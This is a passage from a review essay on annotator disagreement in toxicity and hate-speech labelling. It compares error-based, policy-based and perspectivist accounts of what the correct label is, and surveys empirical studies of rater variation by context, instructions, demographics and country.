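Majumdar and colleagues found the same in practice. Two of the researchers labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts under Bluesky's policy and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.813. Many of these decisions were easy, since 1,000 of the posts came from verified organisations and none of those were unsafe. The researchers then looked at posts that two language models had labelled differently under the same policy. When two researchers independently judged which label was better, their kappa was only 0.27. One post made an obscene remark about Christ, which one model labelled "intolerance" because it targeted Christian beliefs and the other labelled "rude" because it was crude. These posts were selected to be the hardest, so the low figure doesn't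 describe the policy as a whole, but they are also the posts on which a moderator would most want guidance from the policy.

A defender can reply that legal systems face the same difficulty and handle it with precedents. The policy's owner decides the disputed case, and later cases follow that decision. *Case as Judge* (2026) builds a detector that stores decided cases and labels a new text by a vote among similar ones, so an operator can change the policy by editing the stored cases. Its test set of 50,000 posts includes 10,000 whose labels change when the policy does. Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing Bluesky's detailed rules with examples of past decisions, and the best model did about equally well on random posts, with an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.60. Precedents keep the operator in charge of the label, but a defender who relies on them concedes that the written rule did not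 settle it alone.

### Rules that depend on what the author meant

Platform policies often refer to intent. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* quotes rules in force in May 2024. TikTok's definition of hate speech covered content that "intends to or does attack" people over protected attributes. Instagram allowed users to share hate speech in order to challenge it, but asked them to make that purpose clear. Wang and colleagues found that 36% of the definitions that dataset creators reported also referred to intent.

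A short text may not reveal why someone wrote it, so two raters can understand the policy perfectly and still give different labels. There may be a correct answer, since the author knew what they meant, but neither rater can know it, and more detailed guidelines would not solve this.

One remedy is to leave intent out of the rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues did this so that a reader could apply each policy using only the text. This makes labels easier to check but gives up a distinction that platforms want, between abusing people and quoting abuse to condemn it. The text can sometimes show the difference, as Instagram assumes when it asks for a clear statement. Another remedy is to show raters the conversation and the author's earlier posts. *The unappreciated role of intent* recommends more such context but warns that raters may interpret it differently, so agreement could fall even as the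 labels become better informed.

### Splitting the rule into criteria

Raters who apply a rule usually record only their verdict. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that the dataset then doesn't show which guideline decided each text's label. Two raters may agree for different reasons, and the dataset's creators can't tell which part of the rule causes trouble. They could find out by asking raters about each criterion separately. Under Röttger's definition, for example, raters would answer separately whether a post is abusive and whether it targets a protected group, and the post would count as hate speech only if both answers were yes.

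Detectors can use the same approach. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each text, including whether it dehumanised anyone or called for violence. A small decision tree then combined the answers, so a moderator could trace each verdict. Detectors trained directly on a dataset usually scored higher on that dataset, but the checklist's performance dropped less on others. The questions made the standard visible, but the tree learned how to combine the answers from a dataset's labels, so the original raters still influenced the standard.

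Criteria can be unclear or overlap, even when experts write them. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) propose checking for this before fixing the gold labels. For each criterion, they count how often raters disagree about the texts that at least one rater thought it applied to. Including the other texts, where every rater answered "no", would make a rare criterion look reliable. They tested the method on sales arguments in commercial documents, not hate speech. A few of the nine criteria accounted for most of the disagreement, and nearly half of the sentences that met any criterion met more than one.

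Clearer criteria do not reliably improve a detector's score. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested ten models on four hate-speech datasets without training them for the task. Giving a model the dataset's definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of its predictions, but it significantly improved agreement with the gold labels in only 29% of comparisons and reduced it in the same share. Splitting the definition into questions improved agreement in 20% of comparisons and reduced it in about 37%.

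The models may have applied the definitions badly, but a model that followed a definition perfectly would also lose points if the dataset's raters had not followed it. Paschalides and colleagues stress that agreement with a dataset's labels doesn't establish that a model follows the definition. To test that, someone has to label texts under the exact policy the model receives. *AdaGuard* (2026) goes further and scores a model on whether it names every rule a text breaks, which the larger version of the model did correctly for 77.1% of examples.

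### Whose opinion the rule contains

Someone still has to decide what the policy says. Wang and colleagues compare definitions of hate speech to what the sociologist Max Weber called ideal types, simplified pictures that emphasise whatever the observer considers important. A definition that focuses on slurs, for instance, will miss antisemitic conspiracy theories that use coded language.

Two of the datasets in Paschalides and colleagues' test rest on different value judgments. One excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. The other covers hostility based on any actual or perceived innate characteristic, so abuse of white people for being white can count as hate speech there. Raters could agree perfectly under either definition, which would give no reason to prefer one. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that whether a policy is wise doesn't matter for their training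 method. Policies also change. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and X have both revised their rules on transphobic speech, and a label that was correct under the old rule can be wrong under the new one.

Defenders of prescriptive labelling can accept all this and still point out that a majority vote also imposes a standard, one that nobody can read in advance or whose wording nobody can dispute. Röttger and colleagues consider visibility a main advantage of written guidelines, because people can review and challenge them. This is a good argument for publishing the rule, but reading a rule gives users no say in it. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes the rule may disregard minority views if they leave marginalised people out of the drafting. To learn whether users accept the rule, an operator has to ask for their own opinions, which requires descriptive labelling.

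## The case that the label depends on the reader

Perspectivists hold that readers can validly give the same text different labels, and that datasets, detectors and tests should keep those labels. On this view, users' opinions of a comment are what a toxicity label is supposed to record, and a policy records only the opinion of whoever wrote it. For toxicity, the argument runs like this:

1. A text is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive readers out of a discussion.
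2. The same text has this effect on some readers and not on others.
3. Some of these differences are not mistakes. The readers understood the text and the question, and they answered carefully.
4. A text can therefore be toxic for one reader and harmless for another, and any single label misstates the facts for one of them.
5. A detector that reproduces the single label gets full marks even though it is wrong about some readers.

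The label "toxic" on the lava comment is then right for six raters and wrong for four. *Unfairness towards subjective opinions in Machine Learning* (Balayn, Szlávik and Bozzon, 2019) gives another example from the same Wikipedia data, a comment saying that an article is true and that Israeli policies are killing Arab children. Half of its raters called it toxic. Raters disagreed on 61% of the comments in the data, even with the scale merged into two classes.

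Few people dispute that texts affect readers differently. On the error view, those differences are mostly mistakes, and on the policy view, the operator defines toxicity. The conclusion that the label depends on the reader follows only if the label is a claim about each reader, as it is on the Wikipedia scale. Under Dixon's definition, a comment is toxic if it would make "someone" leave. Even a thick-skinned reader could agree that the lava comment would do that, and then one label would be correct for everybody.

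### How the view developed

In 2011 Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm suggested that some language tasks have no real "ground truth", the field's term for the labels it treats as correct. Plank (2022) recounts in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that Alm thought it more useful, for such tasks, to ask whether an answer is acceptable than whether it is right. Alm included tiredness among the reasons people's answers vary, while the error view would count it as a source of mistakes.

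Aroyo and Welty went much further in 2015, claiming that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to agreement. In one of their examples, a sentence described patients with kidney failure who showed signs of a skin disease after receiving a contrast agent. Some workers labeled the relation a cause and others a side effect, and most experts couldn't tell which it was either. Aroyo and Welty also disputed the belief that detailed guidelines improve labels. Under one set of guidelines, raters had to assume that geographic relations don't change, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to escape the chaos in Washington counted as placing her in Washington. Raters who followed the rule would agree perfectly on a label that most readers would call wrong. The example is a fair warning about high agreement scores, but it fits poorly with the claim that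 truth is a matter of agreement, because Aroyo and Welty are objecting that the agreed label misreads the sentence.

Binns and colleagues argued in 2017 that a detector trained on people's labels enforces those people's norms, so no detector can be neutral. This would be true even if every rater agreed, because communities change their minds about what they permit, and the detector would apply past standards to future speech. This political argument doesn't require truth to be relative, and a defender of written policies could accept all of it.

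Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that two views can't both hold, and treats slips of attention separately, as errors. Plank accepts a single truth for questions such as the capital of Italy, but lists "Is this comment toxic?" among those where assuming one often makes no sense. This position is more careful than Aroyo and Welty's. However, the term covers ambiguous texts as well as differences of opinion, and ambiguity is weaker support for perspectivism. For example, the person who wrote "I will take this bitch out" meant either a woman or a dog, even if no rater can tell which.

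Some disagreement is noise, as with the workers who seem to have rushed through Kennedy and colleagues' questions. Some recent statements are less careful about this. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025, say that the ground-truth approach rests on a "positivistic fallacy" that treats human disagreement as technical noise.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

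Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers collect several labels for each text and reduce them to one by a vote or a discussion. In the strong version, they keep all the labels when they train or test a detector.

By this definition, the Wikipedia competition data are weakly perspectivist because they use majority labels. Weak perspectivism is therefore compatible with the belief that each text has one correct label. Its main advantage is that it draws on several people's judgments, but the final label can still represent them poorly. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time.

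Other researchers use the two terms for beliefs instead of procedures. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on reactions to political images, defines weak perspectivism as the belief that a correct answer exists and some raters get closer to it, and strong perspectivism as the belief that several answers are valid and correctness is relative to a group. Someone can use a strongly perspectivist procedure without holding the strongly perspectivist belief. For example, they could train on soft labels, as Wulczyn and colleagues did, just to predict the majority's label better, without believing that any outvoted rater was right.

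To help researchers choose between the versions, an earlier paper of the same title by Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) places tasks on a spectrum from subjective to objective. Neither end exists in practice, because even private reactions depend on a shared language and culture, and even machine measurements depend on circumstances. The paper uses agreement between raters to judge where a task lies, but agreement is an unreliable guide. It cites a kappa of 0.25 for specialists grading slides of ovarian cancer, which is lower than the alpha of 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia. Few people would conclude that a tumour's grade depends on who is looking at it. People can disagree because a question is hard, so low agreement on toxicity doesn't by itself show that several labels are valid.

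### Bias as the exclusion of opinions

In toxicity research, bias usually means that a detector treats texts differently because of the people they mention. For example, it might flag harmless comments because they contain the word "gay". Balayn and colleagues describe another kind of unfairness, toward readers, in which a detector's output reflects some users' opinions more than others'. Ordinary tests for bias would not detect this, because a detector could treat comments about every religion and race the same way and still match the same readers' opinions every time.

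Their measure of unfairness starts with how often each rater disagrees with the majority. They group raters with similar rates, calculate the detector's accuracy against each rater's own labels, and average these figures within each group. The standard deviation of the group averages is the unfairness score, and their mean is the general performance. If a detector is right 80% of the time for one group and 60% for another, its performance is 0.70 and its unfairness is 0.10. The two figures have to be read together, because a detector that was right 55% of the time for both groups would have an unfairness of zero but be nearly useless.

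Balayn and colleagues tried this on the Wikipedia data with two simple models. Unfairness was 0.07 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.04 for the one trained on individual ratings and the raters' age, gender and education. Both had a performance of 0.68, so the second model spread its mistakes more evenly without making more of them on average.

The result depends on how one groups the readers. When Balayn and Bozzon compared groups defined by age, gender and education, the model trained on individual ratings was the more biased of the two. Some groups were tiny, with only 30 raters over 60, so the comparison is shaky. But it shows that a detector can become fairer to people who often dissent and less fair to, say, older people. Binns and colleagues also point out that discrimination law has a list of protected groups, but nobody has a list of the viewpoints a detector must respect,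 or a formula for how far it must reflect them.

Balayn and colleagues propose a detector that takes a comment and a particular reader as input and predicts a label for that reader, so a child and an adult could get different filters. They hope this would also weaken filter bubbles, in which people see little that challenges their views, because the system would no longer ignore minority opinions. Such a detector could just as easily strengthen filter bubbles, since each reader would see only what that reader already tolerates.

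### Whether a bigot's judgment counts

If every reader's opinion is valid, then so, it seems, is the opinion of a racist who finds a racist comment healthy. Some researchers fully accept the premise. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a paper on personalised moderation, treats each hate-speech label as a valid expression of its rater's perspective, not as an error.

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object that this treats all positions on racism and sexism as equally valid. They distinguish offence, a personal reaction whose strength only the reader knows, from hate, which depends on whether a statement contains a prejudice or stereotype. Stereotypes belong to a culture, so researchers can observe and catalogue them. "Women need to be protected" may offend few readers and still be sexist by this standard. Readers also have a motive to deny that a statement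 they agree with is sexist or homophobic, because the label would apply to them too. On this account, raters who disagree about whether a text is hateful are often disagreeing about how much it offends them.

The objection works well against perspectivism about hate speech, if hate speech is defined by its content, but much less well against perspectivism about toxicity, which Dixon defined by its effect. A racist who says that a racist comment wouldn't drive him out of a discussion is probably telling the truth. A site can record his answer as accurate information about one reader without letting it determine what happens to the comment. If he had instead been asked whether the comment was hate speech and said no, Cercas Curry and colleagues could say that he was wrong.

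Philosophers also dispute whether relativism makes all views equally valid. In *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality?*, Pérez Navarro (2022) argues that this idea conflicts with another relativist thesis, roughly that nobody can judge between views from a neutral position, because calling all views equally valid would be such a judgment. A perspectivist can therefore consistently say, from their own standpoint, that the racist is mistaken. That removes the contradiction, but dataset creators still have to decide what to do with his ratings.

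Cercas Curry and colleagues say that whether a statement is racist or sexist depends on its culture and period, and can change. This standard might seem to make a prejudice acceptable in a society where most people hold it. They can answer that what matters is whether a stereotype is present, however acceptable people find it. But somebody still has to decide which generalisations count as stereotypes, and Cercas Curry and colleagues admit that the borders are fuzzy.

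Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, suggest that researchers set explicit limits on acceptable disagreement. Raters can reasonably label a painting of a bird as "painting" or "bird", but not as "cat". Such limits are harder to draw for toxicity, and researchers usually leave them unstated. Khurana and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, note that experts can disagree even when they apply criminal law, but that most people agree on clear cases. Their example is a demand to exclude a group, named by a slur, from society, which they say leaves no room for interpretation. Yet they define texts of this kind by unanimity, which one bigoted rater would break. To keep the single label, someone has to rule that this rater's vote falls outside the limits of acceptable disagreement. That ruling can't come from the ratings, so perspectivists need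 something like a policy here.

### Whether the targets of abuse should count for more

Equal votes give small groups little influence. Suppose a tenth of a site's users belong to a group that a comment attacks, and the site picks ten raters at random. The chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Members of the group would be a majority of the raters for only about one comment in 6,800. When members of the group disagreed with the other raters, the majority vote would almost always match the other raters' view.

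One reason to give targets more weight is that they know more. Cercas Curry and colleagues rely on standpoint theory, which holds that people best understand what they have lived through, and they doubt that guidelines can make up for missing experience. They cite a study in which white raters were much worse than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism. Fleisig and colleagues add that the word "bias" can be misleading here. A rater whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but if that rater understands the context better than the others, the average may reflect the others' prejudice.

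This argument is hard to reconcile with perspectivism. If Black raters are better at identifying racism, then the racism is there to identify, and the white raters who miss it are making errors. The argument therefore supports choosing better judges of a single label, and it applies mainly to hate speech.

Another argument, made by Fleisig and colleagues, is that a system's wrong decisions harm some people more than others. A bystander who misjudges an insult loses little, while its target may stop using the site. This is a reason to give targets' judgments extra weight even if there is no correct label, and it fits a definition of toxicity based on whether people leave. It also means that a dataset can reproduce the population's average opinion and still be unfair.

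The case for consulting targets is strong, but neither argument establishes how much extra weight their judgments should get, so someone has to choose a weight and defend it. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven". Medical labels need doctors, for example, while every member of a community should have a say in its norms. Toxicity seems to need both approaches, because recognising a coded insult takes knowledge and what a forum will tolerate is a shared decision. Members of a targeted group also disagree with each other, and asking them to read abuse for a dataset adds to their burden. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that it is probably impossible to recruit raters who would recognise every instance, or even to know which characteristics they would need.

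### What can still be wrong

Testing a detector requires labels that can be true or false, and labels can still be either under perspectivism, where they describe how particular readers react to a comment. "This comment is toxic for Ana" can be false because Ana may have clicked the wrong button, or a detector may have predicted her reaction badly. A claim that 60% of readers find a comment toxic can also be false.

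In practice, it is hard to tell a minority opinion from carelessness. Aroyo and Welty remove the least clear sentences, then compare each worker's answers with those of the crowd and of every other worker. They classify workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally agree with nobody else. This protects minority opinions only if other workers share them. Balayn and colleagues also want to remove the worst raters before measuring unfairness, which could exclude some of the opinions the measurement is meant to cover. Khurana and colleagues leave open how much an opinion should count if only one person holds it.

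Researchers can check raters' work without comparing raters with each other. Fleisig and colleagues recommend testing whether people give the same text the same label twice, which would catch random clicking without penalising unusual views. It would miss a person who consistently misunderstands the question. Researchers can also include control texts on which they believe no reasonable person would disagree, but that means treating those texts as having correct labels. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and say that researchers still need to work out when it is possible at all. Some disagreements may therefore not be mistakes, even when nobody can say which ones.

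A rater's honest opinion may also differ from the opinion a site needs. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned. Raters who think their answer could get a comment removed may likewise answer differently from raters who think they are only describing it. Also, when paid raters say a comment would make them leave a discussion, they are imagining one they never joined. Balayn and colleagues accept this limitation and use the raters' opinions in place of users' opinions, which the dataset doesn't include.

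### The decision a service still has to make

A site that shows every reader the same comments must either keep or remove each one. If half of its readers find a comment toxic and the other half don't, either choice overrules half of them. The site can learn from individual ratings how many people it is overruling and who they are, but not whom it should overrule.

Fleisig and colleagues don't see this as a reason to abandon perspectivism. They quote Edenberg and Wood's view that free societies always disagree about important norms and still find fair terms of cooperation. A site can do the same if it makes its decision rule explicit, so that people can contest it. Binns and colleagues suggest that a site could choose its rule by finding out why people with an under-represented view leave. It should reduce false positives if they leave because it removes too many of their comments, and false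 negatives if they leave because of what they have to read. Some communities may also legitimately want a homogeneous safe space, where pleasing many kinds of reader isn't a goal.

Fleisig and colleagues argue that if each reader has a separate filter, the difficult decision becomes whether and when to personalise, even though nobody has to accept anybody else's threshold. Letting adults choose how much swearing they see is fairly harmless. But a filter that shows abuse only to people who enjoy it could still help them organise against the target of the abuse, and hiding a threat from the person it names doesn't make that person safer.

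## How much disagreement reflects differing views

The three views of the correct label lead to different expectations about why raters disagree. On the error view, disagreement should shrink when raters take more care. On the policy view, a clearer rule should remove most of it. Perspectivists expect careful raters who understand the text and the question to keep disagreeing with each other, but each to give the same answer if asked again. Researchers have tested these expectations mostly in separate studies, with different texts and raters.

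*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on labelling toxic comments and sorts the causes of disagreement into four groups.

| Cause | How it produces disagreement |
|---|---|
| Raters | They differ in knowledge, opinions and working habits. Some flag any comment with a swear word and miss insults that contain none. |
| Comment | The abuse is in code, hidden by odd spelling or buried in a long text. |
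| Instructions | They don't cover a case, such as a reply that quotes abuse to condemn it. |
| Chance | A rater misclicks, or could go either way on a borderline comment. |

The groups overlap. If a rater misses an insult because it uses new slang, the cause is partly the comment and partly the rater's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish disagreement that would shrink if raters had more time, context and expertise from disagreement that would remain because it comes from differing opinions. They call some of this remaining subjectivity potentially undesirable. For example, a sports fan may find an insult to their own team toxic but a similar insult to a rival team harmless.

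### Careless raters and honest slips

Careless raters are the easiest cause of disagreement to test, because researchers can remove them and see how much disagreement remains. Balayn and Bozzon did this for the Wikipedia toxicity data with CrowdTruth, which assesses raters by comparing them with each other while allowing for unclear texts. After they removed the likely spammers, 51% of raters disagreed with the majority about 15% of the time, 4.5% did so at least 20% of the time, and 10.5% never did. A further 2.33% of raters had doubtful scores, and removing them too did not change this pattern.

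Spam therefore can't account for most of the disagreement in these data, but honest mistakes might. If all raters shared one idea of toxicity and each mislabelled 15% of comments by chance, a majority of ten would still be right about 99% of the time, and each rater would disagree with it on roughly 15% of comments, as half of the Wikipedia raters did. Balayn and Bozzon acknowledge that CrowdTruth can't distinguish occasional mistakes from valid dissent. They also tested its scores by reading the labels of 60 raters and deciding which were correct. This test assumes that each comment has a correct label, which is the point in dispute.

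A better way to separate slips from settled opinions is to have the same people rate the same texts again, as Fleisig and colleagues recommend. Raters who contradict themselves are wavering or making mistakes, whereas a lasting difference of opinion should show up both times. If each rater has some fixed probability of calling a given text toxic, the share of disagreement that comes from raters' own wavering is

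share from wavering = (1 − self-consistency) / (1 − agreement between raters)

If raters contradict themselves on 8% of texts when they rate them twice, for example, and two different raters disagree on 20%, then raters' own inconsistency accounts for 40% of the disagreement. The other 60% comes from lasting differences between raters, which can include mistakes a rater makes consistently as well as differing views. This calculation assumes that raters have forgotten their first answers and haven't changed their minds.

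Tests of raters' self-consistency are rare in this field. In 2021, *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* identified no earlier hate-speech labelling project that had used them. Gavin Abercrombie, Dirk Hovy and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran studied in 2023 how time and a second language influence hate-speech raters' self-consistency. But Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) say in *Who and What?* that their analysis of four large datasets doesn't account for it. The share of disagreement that comes from raters' inconsistency is therefore unknown for most of the data that toxicity researchers use.

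### Missing context

Most toxicity datasets show raters a comment without the conversation around it. If missing context were a major cause of disagreement, raters who saw more of it should agree more.

Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023), in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, tested how context affects toxicity ratings, using 1,500 comments that Reddit's moderators had removed. Some Mechanical Turk workers saw only the comment, while others also saw the title and image of the post it answered. With context, the share of toxic ratings rose from 33.5% to 37.9%, and agreement fell. In the batch of 500 comments used to compare men with women, Fleiss' kappa dropped from 0.36 to 0.20. It also dropped in the batches used to compare age groups and political leanings.

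This is weaker evidence against missing context as an explanation than it looks, because the two groups of workers had different tasks. Those who saw the post judged the comment and the post together, and in 15.7% of the toxic cases they marked only the post as toxic. If that share applies to all the toxic ratings, they rated the comment itself toxic about 32% of the time, slightly less often than the workers without context did. Seeing the post may also have given them more to disagree about. Madhyastha and colleagues call the overall difference significant, but the p-value they print is above 0.05, the usual limit.

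The experiment also used only comments that replied directly to a post, so it didn't test whether earlier remarks in a conversation would help. They would probably help with ambiguous comments such as "Shush sweetie, the adults are talking".

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did show raters the conversation. Three raters judged each comment in its Reddit thread, and the threads covered six languages. Fleiss' kappa for whether a comment might be toxic averaged 0.42 across the languages and was 0.35 in English, where the raters were experts. These figures are no better than those for many datasets without context. But the threads were mostly political arguments that a language model had picked out as likely to contain hate speech, so their comments were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

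### What raters say about their own disagreements

The three English-language raters of ToxiREX later reviewed 47 comments they had all considered toxic, to find out what had caused some of their disagreements. For each comment, they had written down what it implied and answered questions about that implication, such as whom it was about. In the review, they saw each other's answers and classified each difference as an error, a pair of compatible answers, a difference in perspective or something they couldn't resolve.

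One question asked whether the comment made a claim about someone's situation, qualities or behaviour. The three raters gave the same answer for 38% of the comments. Disagreement was attributed to error for 11% of the comments, to different perspectives for 15%, and to compatible answers for 23%. The remaining 13% were wholly or partly unresolved. As an example of compatible answers, one rater might describe what a comment implied about Turkey's president and another what it implied about Turkish people, and both could be right.

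The proportions varied between questions, and error alone accounted for 2% to 21% of the comments. Once the raters corrected their errors and accepted compatible answers, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective.

This is the most direct evidence about causes, because it comes from people who remember or can reconstruct why they chose an answer, but three experts judging their own work may be reluctant to call a considered answer a mistake. The review also left out every comment on which they disagreed about toxicity itself. Answers are often compatible when each rater can pick a different implication, but "toxic" and "not toxic" are compatible only if each answer describes a different reader.

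### Texts that divide readers

Some texts divide raters more than others, and their wording partly predicts which ones. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict the spread of a text's ratings from the text alone. The correlation between predicted and actual spread was about 0.3 in a large toxicity dataset and up to 0.45 in Kennedy and colleagues' hate-speech data. The toxicity correlation is low partly because that dataset has about five ratings per comment, which give only a rough estimate of the spread.

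Spread doesn't show whether raters hold opposite views or merely choose neighbouring points on a scale. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore propose an opposition index:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

Here P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of raters who choose the low end, middle and high end of the scale. The index is 0 if at least one end gets no ratings and 1 if raters split evenly between the two ends. The lava comment has six ratings of toxic, three of neither and one of healthy, so its index is 2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.14. In another of Balayn and Bozzon's examples, a commenter thanks an editor for protecting Wikipedia's templates from "gutless vandals". Four raters called the comment toxic, two neither and four healthy, so its index is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64.

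A high index doesn't necessarily mean that raters have opposed values. Balayn and Bozzon attribute the split over the vandals to the instructions, which didn't say how to rate a comment that praises one person and insults others. Raters on both sides might have given the same answer if asked whether the comment insulted anybody.

### Clearer instructions

Better instructions and more training do raise agreement. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a pilot in which one group of raters applied the definition of hate speech in Malta's criminal code. A second group used a multi-level scheme with which they recorded, among other things, whether a comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a threat. Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 for the first group and 0.69 for the second.

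In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of people who knew Myanmar's politics labelled posts in several rounds. Their average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they can look high when hateful posts are rare.

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, two raters giving their own opinions disagreed 26.1% of the time, compared with 6.3% for two raters following detailed guidelines. Both groups read the same tweets, so misclicks, tiredness and unreadable tweets should have affected both. If they affected both equally, they caused at most 6.3 of the 26.1 percentage points, or about a quarter of the disagreement. The other three quarters would then come from raters applying different standards.

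That estimate is rough. Detailed guidelines may have made people read more carefully, and a rule can settle an ambiguous tweet, for instance by counting a certain slur as hateful whatever the writer meant. Röttger and colleagues also used only tweets that earlier raters had disagreed on. In a random sample of comments, most would be plainly harmless, so there would probably be much less disagreement, with slips causing a larger share of it.

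The experiment supports two interpretations, because nobody asked the second group what they personally thought of the tweets. A defender of written policies can say that the guidelines supplied a missing standard, while a perspectivist can say that the raters kept their opinions but, following the guidelines, stopped reporting them.

### Group differences in the United States

Readers' standards for toxicity may vary with their identity, politics or experience. The largest study of this kind, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, which came from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan.

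Raters disagreed on 85% of the comments, counting differences over whether they would be comfortable seeing them online. This figure is much higher than it would be for ordinary comments because Kumar and colleagues scored candidate comments with Jigsaw's Perspective detector and chose more from the score ranges where raters in a pilot had agreed least.

Other things being equal, people who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, while people who regularly saw others being targeted had 0.78 times the odds, perhaps because they had become desensitised. Odds ratios can sound larger than the differences they describe. If an otherwise similar rater in neither group had a 50% chance of calling a comment toxic, the chance would be 62% for an LGBTQ+ rater and 44% for someone who regularly saw others being targeted.

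The effect of a rater's identity depends on what the comment is about. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues had African American and LGBTQ raters judge news-site comments from the Civil Comments dataset. According to Zhang and colleagues, identity made a statistically significant difference to ratings of content about identity. For instance, LGBTQ people tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters did. Similarly, Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black raters were stricter about comments on Black people than about equally hateful comments on white people.

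Beliefs can also change the order in which people rank texts. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which conservative raters, and raters who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic but more likely to call African American English toxic. A general difference in strictness would have moved both kinds of rating in the same direction, so this result is better evidence of different standards than a difference in how often two groups flag comments would be.

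In a study of 109 people who rated tweets sent to public figures, Hettiachchi and colleagues also found that raters' politics, personality and sexist attitudes were linked to how many tweets they flagged as misogynistic and how often they agreed with experts. These correlations can't show whether a sexist rater who disagrees with the experts is making an error or expressing another opinion, a question on which Cercas Curry and colleagues disagree with strong perspectivists.

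Politics also made a large difference in Madhyastha and colleagues' experiment. By majority vote within each group, right-leaning raters labelled 10.2% of comments toxic without context and 4.8% with it, while left-leaning and centrist raters labelled about a quarter toxic without context. But majority votes exaggerate such gaps. If all comments were equally likely to be flagged, a group whose members each flagged 20% of them would label about 10% toxic by three-person majority, and a group whose members each flagged 33% would label about 25% toxic. Age made no significant difference in that study, and men and women differed significantly only when they saw the context.

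### Differences between countries

Hettiachchi and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Joni Salminen and colleagues, in which workers from 50 countries rated the hatefulness of social-media comments. Average ratings differed significantly between countries, but ratings varied more between individuals than between countries.

D3CODE, a 2024 dataset by Aida Davani and colleagues, suits this question because it has many ratings per comment and records raters' countries and moral values. Maurer and colleagues analysed 139,379 of its toxicity ratings, an average of 32 for each of 4,402 comments. They randomly split the 4,309 raters into two halves with a similar mix of backgrounds and looked for patterns in each half separately.

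Roughly half of the patterns appeared in both halves of the rater pool. How much a rater cared about protecting vulnerable people from harm was the only characteristic that mattered by itself in both. Raters' countries mattered mainly in combination with something else. For example, Egyptian raters in one half responded differently to the number of abusive words in a comment, but this pattern did not appear in the other half. A team that had recruited only the half with the pattern might have reported it as a cultural difference.

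### How little demographics explain

A large number of ratings can make weak evidence about groups look strong. POPQUORN (2023), by Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens, contains 13,036 offensiveness ratings from 262 people, or about 50 each. Pei and Jurgens reported significant differences by race and age, but their model treated each person's ratings as independent evidence about that person's group, even though someone who happens to be strict will be strict in most of their ratings.

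Maurer and colleagues reran the analysis, accounting for how strict each rater was, and no demographic difference remained statistically significant. The estimates hardly changed. Raters aged 25 to 29 still scored comments about 0.30 points lower than the comparison group on a five-point scale, but the standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The data are therefore compatible with a real age difference or none. Kumar and colleagues' model did not account for each rater's strictness, but they had 66 times as many raters, so their main findings are less likely to be due to which raters happened to be recruited.

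Even a real difference between groups may explain very little about individuals' ratings. In Kumar and colleagues' sample, 81% of participants did not identify as LGBTQ+. Suppose the remaining 19% all did, and take the comment with a 50% chance of a toxic rating from one group and 62% from the other. Knowing each rater's group would account for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings, and most of the disagreement would be between people in the same group.

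Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' raters. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an individual behaves like the average member of a group. The researchers trained a model to predict each person's ratings from that person's other ratings, then added information about gender, age, education or sexual orientation. None of it significantly improved the predictions. For women's ratings, F1 was 0.622 without gender information, 0.623 with it, and 0.624 when the researchers randomly assigned raters to made-up gender groups.

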